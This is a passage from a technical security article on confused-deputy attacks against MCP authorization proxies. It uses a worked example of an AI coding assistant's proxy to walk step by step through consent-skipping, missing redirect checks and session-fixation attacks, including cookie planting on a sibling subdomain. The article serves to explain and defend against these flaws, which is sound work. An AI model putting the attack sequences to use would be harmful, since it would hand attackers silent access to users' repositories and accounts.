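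It does recommend making codes expire sooner, typically within 10 to 20 seconds, instead of the ten-minute maximum that OAuth 2.1 recommends. Someone following instructions to copy and paste an address would often miss that deadline, but Hammond's drag-and-drop version is faster, so the deadline is less likely to stop it. For web applications, Connect2id also suggests delivering the code in the body of a request, which keeps it out of the address bar. That doesn't work for installed apps, so the company was still discussing other changes for them with OAuth experts, including ways to authenticate each installation separately.

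## March to June 2025: how a tool proxy gives a user's access to the wrong client

The ConsentFix attackers put Azure CLI's client ID on requests that Azure CLI had not made. An attacker using an MCP proxy doesn't need to copy another client's ID, because the proxy puts its own ID on every request it sends upstream. This design dates from the 26 March 2025 revision of MCP, which added OAuth to the protocol.

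### The March revision

The authorization page of the Model Context Protocol (2025) made authorization optional, but required any implementation to follow OAuth 2.1 and every client to use PKCE. It recommended that both clients and servers support dynamic client registration.

It also required clients to look for the login at the MCP server's domain, without the path. For a server at api.example.com/v1/mcp, that meant api.example.com. A small company that offered tools for GitHub therefore needed login endpoints on its own domain and couldn't just refer Quill to GitHub's login page.

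The page describes how such a server can still rely on another company's login. Ana went through the same seven steps when she connected Quill through RepoBridge. The user makes a decision in only one of those steps, on the other company's site.

The operator has only one application to register with the other company, the MCP server, so the arrangement leads to static client IDs, though the page doesn't mention them.

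The page required servers using this flow to validate all redirect URIs, store the other company's credentials securely, handle session timeouts and errors, and "consider security implications of token chaining". It had no instruction to ask the user which MCP client should get access. RepoBridge could have met every requirement and still been open to attack.

Ready-made software appeared at almost the same time. Irvine-Broque, Kozlov and Maddern, in *Build and deploy Remote Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers to Cloudflare*, presented a library called workers-oauth-provider, which handles tokens and dynamic registration. Their example MCP server, which logs users in through GitHub, takes fewer than 100 lines of code. On 7 April 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) described Cloudflare's package for such servers as recently launched. The library left the login to the developer, including what the user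 would see, so a server worked even if the developer simply sent the user on to GitHub.

### The attack on Ana

Ana connected Quill a few weeks ago. She is still logged in to Codebarn, and her browser still has the cookie that records her consent for rb-1. The steps below apply the Model Context Protocol's description of the attack to her case.

1. The attacker registers a program with RepoBridge, as any MCP client may, and gives a redirect URI on the attacker's own website. RepoBridge returns the client ID c-77.
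2. The attacker generates a PKCE verifier, prepares a login link to RepoBridge for c-77, and sends it to Ana.
3. Ana clicks the link, which leads to RepoBridge's real address. RepoBridge finds c-77 in its records and confirms that the redirect URI matches the registered one exactly.
4. RepoBridge stores the request and writes a new one with rb-1, its own callback address, a fresh state value and a fresh PKCE challenge. It sends Ana's browser to Codebarn, just as it did for Quill.
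5. Codebarn finds that Ana is logged in and that her browser has the cookie for rb-1. It skips the consent page and returns an authorization code.
6. Ana's browser takes the code to RepoBridge's callback address. The state value matches, so RepoBridge redeems the code with its client secret and gets a token for Ana's account.
7. RepoBridge looks up the stored request, which came from c-77. It creates an authorization code of its own and sends Ana's browser to the attacker's website with it.
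8. The attacker redeems that code at RepoBridge with the PKCE verifier and receives a RepoBridge token in Ana's name.

Ana has not approved anything since she clicked. She may see a few addresses flash past before the attacker's site loads, and the attacker can put anything on that page.

OAuth's usual checks all passed. The state value matched because Ana's browser had started the request, the PKCE check succeeded because the attacker had created the verifier, and the redirect URI matched because the attacker had registered it.

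The attacker doesn't get the Codebarn token, so the damage depends on what RepoBridge's tools can do. Irvine-Broque and colleagues give the example of a proxy that has permission to read all of a user's Gmail but offers only one tool, which reads travel bookings from a few senders. Someone with a stolen token for that proxy could read the bookings and nothing else. Separate tokens limit the damage in this way only when the proxy's tools are narrow. If RepoBridge had a tool that could send any request to Codebarn, the attacker could do nearly everything that Ana had allowed RepoBridge to do.

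### What the client ID rb-1 proves

| | Quill's login | The attacker's login |
|---|---|---|
| Client ID at RepoBridge | c-41 | c-77 |
| Redirect URI at RepoBridge | an address on Ana's laptop | the attacker's website |
| Client ID at Codebarn | rb-1 | rb-1 |
| Redirect URI at Codebarn | RepoBridge's callback address | RepoBridge's callback address |
| Account at Codebarn | Ana's | Ana's |
| Secret that redeems Codebarn's code | RepoBridge's | RepoBridge's |

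Codebarn can use only the last four rows to tell the two logins apart, and those rows are the same in both. The state value and the PKCE challenge differ, but they are random and change with every login anyway.

Codebarn has behaved correctly. The request came from RepoBridge, Ana had approved RepoBridge, and RepoBridge authenticated itself with its secret when it redeemed the code. Requiring stronger proof, such as a signature made with a private key, would not stop the attack, because RepoBridge would supply that too.

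The mistake is in RepoBridge's design. Ana agreed at Codebarn to let RepoBridge read her repositories, and RepoBridge treated this as consent for any client connecting through it. This made no difference during her first login, because she had started it from Quill and wanted Quill to have access. During the attacker's login, nobody asked her whether c-77 could have access. The static client ID identifies RepoBridge but not the client connecting through it.

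In Gallo's terms, the attacker is the user, RepoBridge is the deputy, and the privilege is the right to read Ana's repositories. Hardy's customer chose which file the compiler would overwrite, whereas here the attacker chooses the address that receives the access. Ana's browser is also a deputy because, as in cross-site request forgery, it attaches her Codebarn login to a request that someone else created.

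The attack is also hard to spot afterwards, because Codebarn's records would show another ordinary login by RepoBridge. Ana's only remedy at Codebarn would be to revoke RepoBridge's access, which would cut off Quill too.

RepoBridge's records include c-77, but an administrator may not notice it. According to the Model Context Protocol's blog, each installation of an application typically registers separately, so they may find hundreds or even thousands of records for the same program. If an attacker named c-77 "Quill", it would appear as one more record under that name.

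### The four conditions

The Model Context Protocol's current guidance lists four conditions, all of which must be present for the attack to work:

1. The proxy uses a static client ID with the upstream authorization server.
2. The proxy lets MCP clients register dynamically, and each gets its own client ID.
3. The upstream authorization server sets a consent cookie after the first authorization.
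4. The proxy doesn't obtain proper consent for each client before it sends the user upstream.

Removing them one at a time shows what each contributes.

Without the static client ID, RepoBridge would have a separate ID at Codebarn for every program behind it. The attacker's request would arrive under an ID that Ana had never approved, so Codebarn would show its consent page. The page would probably display whatever name the attacker had chosen, but Ana could at least refuse. But Codebarn registers clients only by hand, which is why RepoBridge exists. Glama's *Security Best Practices*, a copy of the guidance as it apparently stood in June 2025, describes the attack only for upstream servers that don't support dynamic registration. The current text sensibly drops that restriction, since a proxy may use one ID even where the upstream server would issue more.

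**Without dynamic registration**, RepoBridge would accept only the clients that its operator had added. The attacker would have to use Quill's client ID, and RepoBridge would then send the code to Quill's address on Ana's laptop. The attacker would need to run a program on her machine to collect it. But legitimate assistants that the operator hadn't added couldn't connect either.

One compromise is to keep registration open but restrict the return addresses, which the Model Context Protocol's blog suggests as a defence against false client names. If RepoBridge accepted only localhost addresses and a short list of known domains, an attacker could still register, but not with their own website. The attack requires that a stranger can add a new return address without review, and in 2025 dynamic registration was the usual way to do that. The protocol project has since deprecated dynamic registration,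 but the attack still works against proxies that support it.

**Without remembered consent**, Codebarn would show Ana its consent page every time. The page would name RepoBridge, which she uses and has approved before, rather than c-77. The attack would need one more click from her, and many people would probably click. Of the four removals, this one protects users least, although the attack would no longer be silent.

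The proxy may also be unable to make the authorization server ask for consent again. GitHub documents a "prompt" parameter, but its only listed value shows the account picker, which doesn't ask the user whether to grant access. The word "cookie" in the list is also a little narrow, because a server may store the approval with the user's account, where clearing the browser's cookies doesn't remove it.

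The need for remembered consent limits the number of potential victims. Someone who had never used RepoBridge would see Codebarn's consent page, and might wonder why an unfamiliar service wanted their code.

If RepoBridge required consent for each client, it would show Ana a page of its own before sending her browser to Codebarn. The page would ask whether c-77, which redirects to the attacker's website, may use RepoBridge in her name. If she refused, Codebarn would never receive a request.

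The missing consent page is the only condition that RepoBridge's operator can remove without giving something up. The operator uses a single client ID because Codebarn offers no practical alternative, MCP clients expect open registration, and Codebarn decides how long to remember consent. But a consent page works only if Ana reads it. According to the Model Context Protocol's blog, an attack in which a client falsely calls itself Claude Desktop takes little effort, because the attacker only has to trick the user into clicking a link and consenting. If the proxy has no consent page of its own, the attacker only needs the user to click the link.

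### A missing redirect check in Cloudflare's library

The first flaw to receive a public identifier in this period was a different one, in the workers-oauth-provider library. Cloudflare's *CVE-2025-4143* (2025), the official vulnerability record, dates its disclosure to 30 April 2025. When a login began, the library didn't check that the redirect URI was on the client's record. It checked only later, when a program tried to redeem the authorization code.

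By then it was too late, because the browser had already delivered the code to whatever address the opening request contained, and an attacker who began the request also had the PKCE verifier. According to the record, the check at the start is much more important than the later one.

The attacker didn't have to register anything. If RepoBridge had used the library, the attacker could have sent a request with Quill's own client ID and a return address on the attacker's website. The attack also needed an application that automatically approved any client the user had approved before. The library left that choice to developers, but according to the record, many applications approved clients this way.

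So a proxy could have asked for consent for each client, recorded the answers correctly and still sent the code to the wrong address, because c-41 was on Ana's list of approved clients. A record of approved client IDs is useful only if the proxy also checks that the return address matches the one registered for that ID.

Cloudflare rated the flaw 6.0 out of 10, a medium severity, and fixed it in version 0.0.5. The next day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment that listed no exploitation. In a note in the record, the library's author says they knew the requirement well and thought about it a lot while designing the library, but forgot to put the check in the code. This suggests that more guidance would not have prevented the mistake, though a test might have.

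### The Python SDK and the rule of June 2025

On 7 May, the GitHub user pcarleton (2025) proposed a change to the MCP Python SDK, the project's Python library for writing MCP software. The example server sat in front of GitHub. pcarleton explained that the server needed a consent screen for each newly registered client, because GitHub would otherwise skip its own screen and tokens could leak.

The proposal was unfinished. It required every developer who used the library to write the functions that look up earlier consent, and it gave them no way to replace the default consent page. pcarleton planned to make both optional, and was considering whether to keep only an abstract version in the library and move the working page to the examples. A page built into the library protects developers who have never heard of the problem, but it may not suit their product or the way they store data. Developers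 can adapt an example more easily, but they are also more likely to leave it out.

The proposal linked to a draft of MCP's security guidance that already had a section on the confused deputy problem. The project published the finished version six weeks later, in the revision of 18 June 2025. That revision's change list (Model Context Protocol, 2025) includes a new page of security best practices, which Auth0's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Spec Updates from June 2025* (2025) also describes as new.

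Under the June authorization page of the Model Context Protocol (2025), a proxy with a static client ID "MUST obtain user consent for each dynamically registered client" before it forwards the user to the upstream server. The page adds that the upstream server may also require its own consent, so a new user could have to approve two consent pages in a row.

The same passage attributes the attack to "stolen authorization codes", which is slightly misleading because the proxy issues the code to the attacker's client and delivers it to that client's registered address. A developer who took the phrase literally might have relied on PKCE, which doesn't stop this attack.

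OAuth 2.0 already required a proxy that issues tokens to MCP clients to get explicit consent, because such a proxy is an authorization server. The June sentence made clear that the proxy can't leave this duty to the upstream server.

The security page that the Model Context Protocol now publishes under the 2025-06-18 address is more detailed than the original June guidance. It lists the four conditions, requires a registry of approved clients, and gives specific instructions for the consent page and its cookies. Glama's copy, whose links point to the June revision, has the same eight-step description of the attack, but its only countermeasure is the one-sentence rule. The longer text seems to date from the revision of 25 November 2025. The Model Context Protocol (2025) recorded an update to the security guidance among that revision's minor changes, and Obsidian Security gives the same date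 for the explicit advice on these attacks.

The June revision removed one reason for building proxies. An MCP server could now name a separate authorization server, so the login no longer had to be on the MCP server's own domain. The revision also dropped the seven-step flow through another company's login. But most providers still didn't issue client IDs automatically, so developers kept building proxies.

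Between June and November, those developers were clearly required to ask the user but had very little instruction on how to do it. The rule didn't specify what the consent page should show, whether the proxy could store the answer, or how to make sure that the person who approved the client was the one who then logged in upstream. Within weeks, security researchers were reporting proxies that asked for consent and still gave access to an attacker.

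## The consent registry: what it records and when it is checked

The Model Context Protocol guidance that replaced the one-sentence rule of June 2025 requires a consent registry, which lists the client IDs each user has approved. The proxy must check the registry before it starts the upstream login. It must also store consent decisions securely, in a database on its own server or in cookies specific to that server.

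Codebarn already remembers that Ana approved rb-1. With a registry, RepoBridge also remembers that she approved c-41.

### The entry and the check

The guidance requires an entry to hold only a user and a client ID. A more careful proxy would store something like this:

| Field | Ana's entry for Quill | Why the proxy needs it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ana's account, or the browser she used | another person's approval must not count as hers |
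| Client ID | c-41 | approval of one client must not cover another |
| Redirect URI | a localhost address on her laptop | if the client's return address changes, she should see the new one |
| Scopes | read repositories | approval to read must not cover a later request to delete |
| Time | 2 March 2026, 10:14 | the entry can expire |

The check itself is short:

```
on a login request (client_id, redirect_uri, scopes):
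    client = registrations[client_id]
    if there is no such client, or redirect_uri is not on its record:
        show an error and stop

    entry = registry[user, client_id]
    if entry exists, has not expired,
       and covers redirect_uri and scopes:
        go upstream
    else:
        show the consent page
        if the user refuses: stop
        save (user, client_id, redirect_uri, scopes, now)
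        go upstream

to go upstream:
    create a state value for this browser
    send the browser to the upstream server with the static client ID
```

The redirect check comes first because a correct registry doesn't help if the authorization code goes to the wrong address, as the flaw in Cloudflare's library showed. If the check fails, the proxy has to show the error on its own page, since it has no verified address to send the browser to. The state value comes last because a proxy that sets its state cookie before the user approves lets an attacker skip the consent page.

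### Ana's case with a registry

Suppose RepoBridge has added a registry and Ana approved Quill on 2 March. Three weeks later, Quill needs a new token and opens Ana's browser at RepoBridge with c-41. RepoBridge finds her entry, confirms that the address and scopes match, and sends the browser to Codebarn as rb-1. Codebarn finds its own record of her consent and returns a code, so Ana only sees a tab open and close.

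The next day Ana clicks the attacker's link. Its return address matches the one the attacker registered for c-77, so the redirect check passes. But the registry has no entry for Ana and c-77, so RepoBridge displays its consent page. The page shows that a program calling itself Quill wants to read her repositories, and that RepoBridge will send the access to a website she doesn't know. Codebarn has not yet received a request, so its stored consent for rb-1 can't help the attacker, who gets nothing if Ana closes the tab.

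If she clicks "allow", the attack proceeds as before, and RepoBridge also saves an entry for c-77. The attacker's later links will then work without a consent page until the entry expires.

Refusing carries a smaller risk, the phishing redirect that Lodderstedt and colleagues describe. The refusal handler in Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers* sends the browser back to the client, so Ana would land on the attacker's website after refusing, unless RepoBridge confirmed the refusal on its own page.

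### What the consent page must show

The Model Context Protocol requires the consent page to identify the client by name, list the third-party permissions it is requesting, and show its registered redirect URI. The page for an attacker's client could show the same name and permissions as Quill's, but the attacker can't copy the redirect URI because the authorization code has to arrive somewhere the attacker controls. For a desktop application, the URI shows little more than "localhost". Cloudflare's library therefore reports when the address is local, so that the developer can have the page explain that access will go to an app on the user's computer.

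The rule about names is debatable, since clients choose their own. The changelog of the AT Protocol, which the social network Bluesky uses, records the opposite decision, not to display the names of untrusted clients (copy on gitea.moe). If RepoBridge did the same, Ana would see c-77 and a web address. This is less friendly but contains nothing false. However, the real Quill would be just as hard to recognise.

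Under the guidance, the consent page should list the third-party permissions, meaning those that Codebarn will grant to RepoBridge. The client may get much less access than that if RepoBridge's tools are narrow. Cloudflare's first example page instead lists the proxy's own scopes, which have names like "mcp:read" and would mean little to most users. Its second example, a proxy for GitHub, shows the client's name and the destination but no permissions, although the same guide requires the page to show them.

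The page must also resist clickjacking and cross-site request forgery. The proxy prevents clickjacking by sending a header that forbids framing, and request forgery by putting a secret in the form. Without the secret, another site could submit the form, and the registry would record an approval Ana hadn't given.

Cloudflare warns that every string on the page can come from the client. Code in a client's name could run on RepoBridge's own page and press the button, so the proxy has to escape these strings before displaying them.

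### Cloudflare's successive versions

Glama's *workers-oauth-utils.ts* is a copy of the consent code in Cloudflare's early template. When a user approved a client, the server added its ID to a list, signed the list with a secret key, and stored it in the browser as a cookie called "mcp-approved-clients". On the next login, the server verified the signature and, if the list contained the client's ID, sent the browser straight to GitHub.

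The signature stopped users and attackers from editing the list, but the design had several weaknesses:

- An entry contained only a client ID, so an approval covered any scopes that the client asked for later.
- The cookie lasted a year, although comments in the same file describe a 30-day default. Each new approval issued the whole list again with a fresh year, so an old approval could last indefinitely.
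- The page showed the client's name and redirect URIs but no scopes.
- Nothing prevented framing, and the form had no secret. The server took the client ID from the submitted form, so another site could have submitted an approval for a client of its choice.

Another copy of the file on Glama begins with a comment that it comes from "the GitHub/Google implementations". Developers were evidently copying the code from project to project, so a correction to Cloudflare's original would not have reached those copies.

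By August 2026, Cloudflare's guide had a section called "Approved clients registry". The cookie now lasted 30 days, and the guide explained how to protect the form and block framing. Each entry was still only a client ID, and each approval still renewed the whole list.

The October 2026 version moves most of this work into the library. When the page opens, the library stores the login request on the server and gives the form only a single-use handle, so a forged submission can't swap in another client or redirect URI. The function `isConsentRemembered` returns true only if the user has already approved the same client, redirect URI and scopes.

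The library now records approvals and looks them up later only if the developer's code tells it to, and neither example server in the guide includes that code. A proxy copied from these examples will ask for approval at every login, whereas proxies copied from the early template kept each approval for a year.

### When the proxy doesn't know who the user is

The guidance calls for a registry per user, but a proxy like RepoBridge can often identify the user only from the upstream login, which must come after the registry check. Cloudflare's GitHub example has this problem because the server gets the user's ID only after GitHub has sent the browser back.

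One solution is for the proxy to have its own user accounts. Cloudflare's other example checks that the user has signed in before it shows the consent page. That works well for a company whose customers already have accounts, but a free tool that only connects an assistant to Codebarn would have to make every user create one.

The proxy could also ask for consent after the upstream login, when it knows the account, and withhold its own authorization code until the user approves. This would stop the attacker from getting a code, but it breaks the rule that the consent check must come first. RepoBridge would already hold a Codebarn token from a request that Ana never agreed to.

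The common solution is to recognise the browser instead of the person, which is what a cookie does:

| | Table on the server | Signed cookie |
|---|---|---|
| Whose approval it records | an account's | a browser's |
| Works before the upstream login | only if the proxy has its own login | yes |
| New device or cleared cookies | the approval remains | the proxy asks again |
| Two people share a browser | each has separate entries | one inherits the other's approvals |
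| Withdrawing one approval | the operator deletes a row | the operator can't reach the cookie until the browser returns |
| Listing who approved a suspicious client | a simple search | not possible from the cookies |

The cookie's failures are mostly harmless, because a missing cookie only causes another prompt. But when people share a browser, one person's approval can carry over to another. If Ana approves Quill on a family computer and her brother later starts a login from Quill in the same browser, RepoBridge won't ask him to approve it.

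A database is better than cookies for an operator who has to respond to an attack. If someone reported c-77, RepoBridge could look up everyone who had approved it and warn them. With cookies alone, it could delete c-77's registration to stop new logins, but it couldn't tell from the registry who was affected.

Login providers that already have user accounts can keep the consent record in them. In ForgeRock's *Allowing the OAuth 2.0 Provider to Save Consent*, the server saves the approved scopes in the user's profile and asks again only if a request includes a scope that no saved entry covers. It can combine entries, so a user who approved reading one day and writing another isn't asked again when a request includes both.

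### New IDs and old approvals

A registry has no consent recorded for a new client ID, even if the user approved the same program under an earlier one. If Ana reinstalls Quill, or Quill loses its stored ID, it will register again and receive a new ID, say c-98. RepoBridge will then ask her to approve a program that she approved weeks ago. According to FastMCP, local MCP clients also use random ports that change between sessions. A registry that compared ports would require approval again each time, so it makes sense to ignore the port for localhost addresses, as OAuth does when it matches redirect URIs.

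These extra prompts make the attack easier because Ana learns that Quill's prompt sometimes reappears for no obvious reason. When a prompt for c-77 appears under the same name, it looks like another repeat.

Matching clients by name would remove the prompts, but it would also let in anyone who called their program Quill. A sample proxy described on Ecosyste.ms keeps one cookie for approved clients and another for denied ones. Remembering refusals gives little protection, though, because an attacker whom Ana has refused can register a new ID and try again.

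When the ID is familiar, an entry shows that Ana once approved c-41, but not that Quill is the program using it now. A hostile game like the one that copied quill-app could also copy c-41, and RepoBridge would find the entry and skip the consent page. Under Denniss and Bradley's rule for installed apps, RepoBridge should ask Ana again. Relying on a remembered approval is therefore reasonable for a web application that receives its authorization code at its own domain, but hard to justify for a desktop program, as many MCP clients are.

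FastMCP now requires user approval at every login by default. This meets the purpose of the registry rule, since no client gets access without an approval for that login. Such a proxy doesn't strictly need a registry, although the guidance still requires one. Operators can choose to reuse approvals, but FastMCP describes this as weaker.

For proxies that do remember consent, the guidance suggests that state values expire after about ten minutes but sets no limit for registry entries. Users are unlikely to remove old entries themselves. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2021) surveyed people about the apps connected to their accounts. Of the participants who had such apps, 49% didn't know that at least one of the apps they were shown had access. The second survey included 95 people who had said they had never granted access or weren't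 sure, and 52 of them had granted it. If a registry entry expires after a month, the approval ends even if the user has forgotten giving it.

If Ana removes c-77 from the registry, RepoBridge will ask for her consent the next time c-77 requests access, but the attacker's existing token will still work. RepoBridge also has to cancel the tokens it issued to c-77. Some upstream services let account holders revoke an application's access at any time, as Cloudflare's *Improved OAuth experience for consent and management* (2026) describes, but only the proxy can list the individual clients behind it and let users remove each one.

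### Do people read consent pages?

So far we have assumed that Ana reads the page and acts on what it says. The research on this is discouraging, though none of the studies below tested an MCP proxy's consent page.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises older work on permission screens and warnings. That work found that few people paid attention to or understood the permissions that phone apps listed at installation. People accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate. The effect of a warning depended strongly on its design.

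More recent evidence comes from AI agents, which often ask for permission. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, for instance by switching on a mode that allows everything. Reviewing each action instead could mean answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge. The reports cover only problems, so they can't show how often people read a prompt and correctly refused.

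*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Most of the actions in which the agent overreached had explicit human approval at the time. For their own study, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. A consent registry treats even a single click as a standing preference.

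People also agree to things they haven't understood. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) asked 293 parents to consider a learning app for children and tested them on its privacy policy. In the versions where a poor score had no consequences, 97.3% of those who scored below the threshold consented.

Other results are more encouraging. Participants in *OAuthHub* (2026) understood the permissions that OAuth apps requested, and in all three scenarios over 40% were more likely to deny the original requests. In *Influences of Displaying Permission-related Information on Web Single Sign-On Login Decisions* (2023), a study of 200 people, habit and convenience were among the main reasons for choosing a login option, but many participants switched to a more private one after seeing how the options' permissions differed.

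The two sets of findings are compatible. Survey participants are asked directly about permissions, whereas Ana would see the page on her way to whatever the attacker's link had promised, and would probably give it less thought. But a proxy asks about a client once or at each login, not hundreds of times in a session, so users are more likely to notice its page than an agent's prompts. The login study also suggests that people respond when a page shows them an important difference. RepoBridge could therefore display the destination more prominently than the name, and perhaps add that Ana has already approved another client called Quill with a different address.

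Letting users grant fewer permissions may also help. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* (2026) explains that an MCP server tends to request every permission an agent might use, a list that users can hardly evaluate. Cloudflare now lets developers mark some permissions as optional so users can deselect them, though accepting the consent page's defaults still grants the full set. If RepoBridge offered this, its registry would have to record the permissions Ana granted rather than those Quill requested.

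*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra et al., 2026) tested a similar idea on individual tool calls. Many AI applications offer only "Allow Once" and "Always Allow", and the second continues to apply long after the task that prompted it. The paper's system offers standing permissions with limits, such as searching only one folder. Participants chose these 3.5 times as often as they chose unlimited ones in the ordinary design, and 15 of the 16 preferred the new system. This evidence is preliminary, because the study was small and the researchers built the system themselves. The study also assumed that the MCP servers were not malicious, so it doesn't show whether people would notice a false client.

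### Forcing the upstream consent page

If the attack depends on Codebarn skipping its consent page, RepoBridge could ask Codebarn to show the page every time. OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, defines a request parameter for this, and some providers support it. RepoBridge would then need no registry or consent page of its own. The page would be on Codebarn's domain, where the attacker can't alter it and Codebarn is responsible for preventing framing and forgery.

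The trouble is what the page would say:

| | RepoBridge's own consent page | Codebarn's consent page |
|---|---|---|
| Program named in the attacker's request | "Quill", as the attacker chose | RepoBridge |
| Where the access will go | the attacker's website | RepoBridge |
| Different from the page for the real Quill? | yes, in the address | no |

Even if Ana read every word on Codebarn's page, she couldn't tell the attacker's login from her own. According to FastMCP, ordinary upstream consent typically authorizes the proxy's shared application without identifying the client behind it, so it generally can't replace the proxy's own consent page.

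The extra click still gives some protection to a proxy that has no other defense, because Ana might be suspicious of a Codebarn request that appeared when she hadn't opened Quill. But she would see the same page at every legitimate login and get used to approving it. The proxy also can't force the page at every provider. GitHub's "prompt" parameter, for example, is too limited to do this.

FastMCP has an "external" setting for operators who have another system that identifies each client and ties the approval to that client's login. This setting turns off FastMCP's consent page. It behaves exactly like the setting that disables consent, except that FastMCP doesn't log a security warning. FastMCP doesn't provide the other system or check that one exists.

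## July to November 2025: account takeovers that got past the consent page

Whatever consent page it uses, a proxy must also make sure that the person who approves a client is the one who then logs in upstream. Obsidian Security found that the MCP servers of several well-known organisations didn't do this, and reported the flaws in July and August 2025. The vendors fixed them in late September. Obsidian's public report followed in January 2026, according to *La vulnerabilidad OAuth en MCP que roba cuentas con un click* (Blanco, 2026).

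The simplest flaw was that the proxy had no consent page of its own, which is how the attacker got into Ana's account. The other attacks worked even though the proxy had a consent page.

### The attacker approves and Ana logs in

Suppose RepoBridge now has a consent page and a correct registry, and Ana has approved only Quill.

1. The attacker registers c-77 with a redirect URI on the attacker's website and opens RepoBridge's login page for it in the attacker's own browser.
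2. RepoBridge finds no approval for c-77 and shows its consent page. The attacker clicks "allow", and RepoBridge records the approval.
3. RepoBridge creates a state value, notes that it belongs to the request from c-77, and sends the attacker's browser to Codebarn. The attacker stops there and copies the address.
4. The attacker sends that address to Ana. It leads to Codebarn's real site.
5. Ana clicks. Codebarn finds that she is logged in and has approved rb-1, so it sends her browser to RepoBridge's callback address with an authorization code and the attacker's state value.
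6. RepoBridge recognises the state value and looks up the approved request from c-77. It redeems the code and now holds a token for Ana's account.
7. RepoBridge sends her browser to the attacker's website with an authorization code of its own, which the attacker redeems.

Ana never saw RepoBridge's consent page because the link bypassed it. If she had checked the link before clicking, she would have seen the address of a service she uses.

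The registry correctly records that the attacker approved c-77, and it has no entry for Ana. But RepoBridge checks the registry only when a login begins, and the attacker's browser began this one. When Ana's browser arrives at the callback address, RepoBridge doesn't check whether she was the one who approved c-77. If someone later reported c-77 and the operator searched the registry for people to warn, the search would find only the attacker.

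RepoBridge could check the registry again when a browser reaches its callback address, if it can identify the user or the browser at that point. It would find no entry for Ana and c-77 and could stop there. Obsidian Security recommends fixing the state value instead, which also works for a proxy that doesn't remember approvals.

PKCE doesn't stop the attack in either login. The attacker made the verifier for the login at RepoBridge. RepoBridge made the one for the login at Codebarn and stored it with the state value, so it finds the right verifier when Ana's browser returns. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni et al., 2026), a draft from the OAuth working group, explains that the victim's browser both makes the authorization request and brings back the response, so the link that PKCE checks is intact. OAuth 2.1 otherwise allows PKCE to replace the state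 value, but it therefore can't do so here.

### The same flaw elsewhere

The first version of OAuth had this problem. CGISecurity's *OAuth Session Fixation Security Flaw Discovered* (2009) quotes an advisory in which the attacker logs in to a legitimate website, starts to connect an outside account, and saves the authorization URL instead of following it. The attacker then persuades a victim to click it. In 2009 the victim still had to approve the legitimate website, but with a proxy, the upstream server may have remembered an earlier approval, in which case one click is enough.

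Obsidian Security classifies the attack as cross-site request forgery. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems* that it works in the opposite direction from the usual forgery against an OAuth login. The attacker ends up connected to the victim's account, which is usually worse than the victim ending up connected to the attacker's.

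Luo and colleagues studied apps and AI platforms that let users link accounts at outside services, and found 40 vendors vulnerable to this kind of attack. The attacker needs only an ordinary account with the app, not a false client, because the app attaches the victim's access to the account that started the login. Amazon, whose Bedrock AgentCore service was among those affected, now sends the browser back to the application where the user is signed in before it completes the link. Obsidian Security's *New OAuth Phishing Threat* describes the same fault in platforms that connect to many business applications through a single interface.

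The draft by Würtele and colleagues turns this into a general requirement that the user who begins an OAuth login must be the one who completes it. The version the IETF posted in July 2026 also has a section called "Shared Consent in Brokered OAuth".

### Four rules for the state value

The state value is supposed to tie a response to the browser that began the request, but RepoBridge used it only to find the request. In Obsidian Security's fix, the proxy sets a cookie in the user's browser when the user approves a client, and records which state value goes with that cookie. When a browser arrives at the callback address, the proxy checks its cookie against the state value and refuses the login if they don't match. With this fix, RepoBridge would refuse Ana's login without issuing a code, because the cookie from the approval of c-77 is in the attacker's browser.

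The proxy still needs its consent page because, in the original attack, Ana's own browser opened RepoBridge's login page. That browser would have received the cookie and passed this check.

Under the Model Context Protocol's guidance, the proxy also must not set the cookie until the user has approved. Suppose RepoBridge set it as soon as a browser opened a login request. An attacker could make Ana's browser open a request from c-77, which would set the cookie, and then send the browser straight to Codebarn with the matching state value. RepoBridge would accept Codebarn's response although nobody had answered the consent page.

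The attacker would have to know the state value, which is impractical if the value is random, as the guidance requires. But some proxies build it from the details of the request, so an attacker may be able to work it out. *1 Click, Zero Permission* (2026), by Snyk, which sells security tools to developers, includes predictable state values among the flaws that can remain in logins that check state.

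The value must also work only once, so the proxy deletes it after checking it. If the value were reusable and the proxy had failed to tie it to a browser, the attacker could approve c-77 once and send the same address to any number of people. A reusable value would also be a risk after a legitimate login, because its cookie would still be in Ana's browser. Anyone who found the value in a log or her browsing history could send a forged response that passed the check.

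Finally, the value expires after ten minutes, so a link that has been in someone's inbox overnight won't work. This seems the weakest of the four rules, because the attacker can send Ana a link to a web page that creates a new address when she opens it.

### Planting the attacker's cookie

The repaired proxy recognises a browser by its cookie. Many proxies have no user accounts, so their cookies aren't linked to a person. Anyone can start a login, approve a client and receive a valid cookie. Obsidian Security therefore tried putting the attacker's cookie into the victim's browser.

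Browsers make this easier than one might expect. A server on one subdomain may set a cookie for the whole parent domain, and the browser will then send it to the other subdomains as well. The server that receives the cookie gets its name and value, with no indication of which subdomain set it. An attacker who wants to plant a cookie for a proxy therefore needs only one weak subdomain on the same parent domain. Obsidian lists three kinds of weakness:

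- The company has abandoned a subdomain but left it pointing to an outside host, where the attacker can claim it.
- A page on some subdomain has a flaw that lets the attacker run a script there.
- A server can be made to add the attacker's text to its response headers, including the header that sets cookies.

Obsidian demonstrated the attack on Wix, the website-building company. Wix's MCP server set a ten-minute cookie called "wix_code_verifier" on its consent page. The attacker started a login on the MCP server and kept the cookie and the address at Wix's authorization server. A malicious page on the weak subdomain then planted the cookie in the victim's browser and sent the browser to that address. Wix's authorization server had a record of the victim's earlier consent and returned a code. The MCP server checked the state value against the cookie, and they matched because both came from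 the attacker's login.

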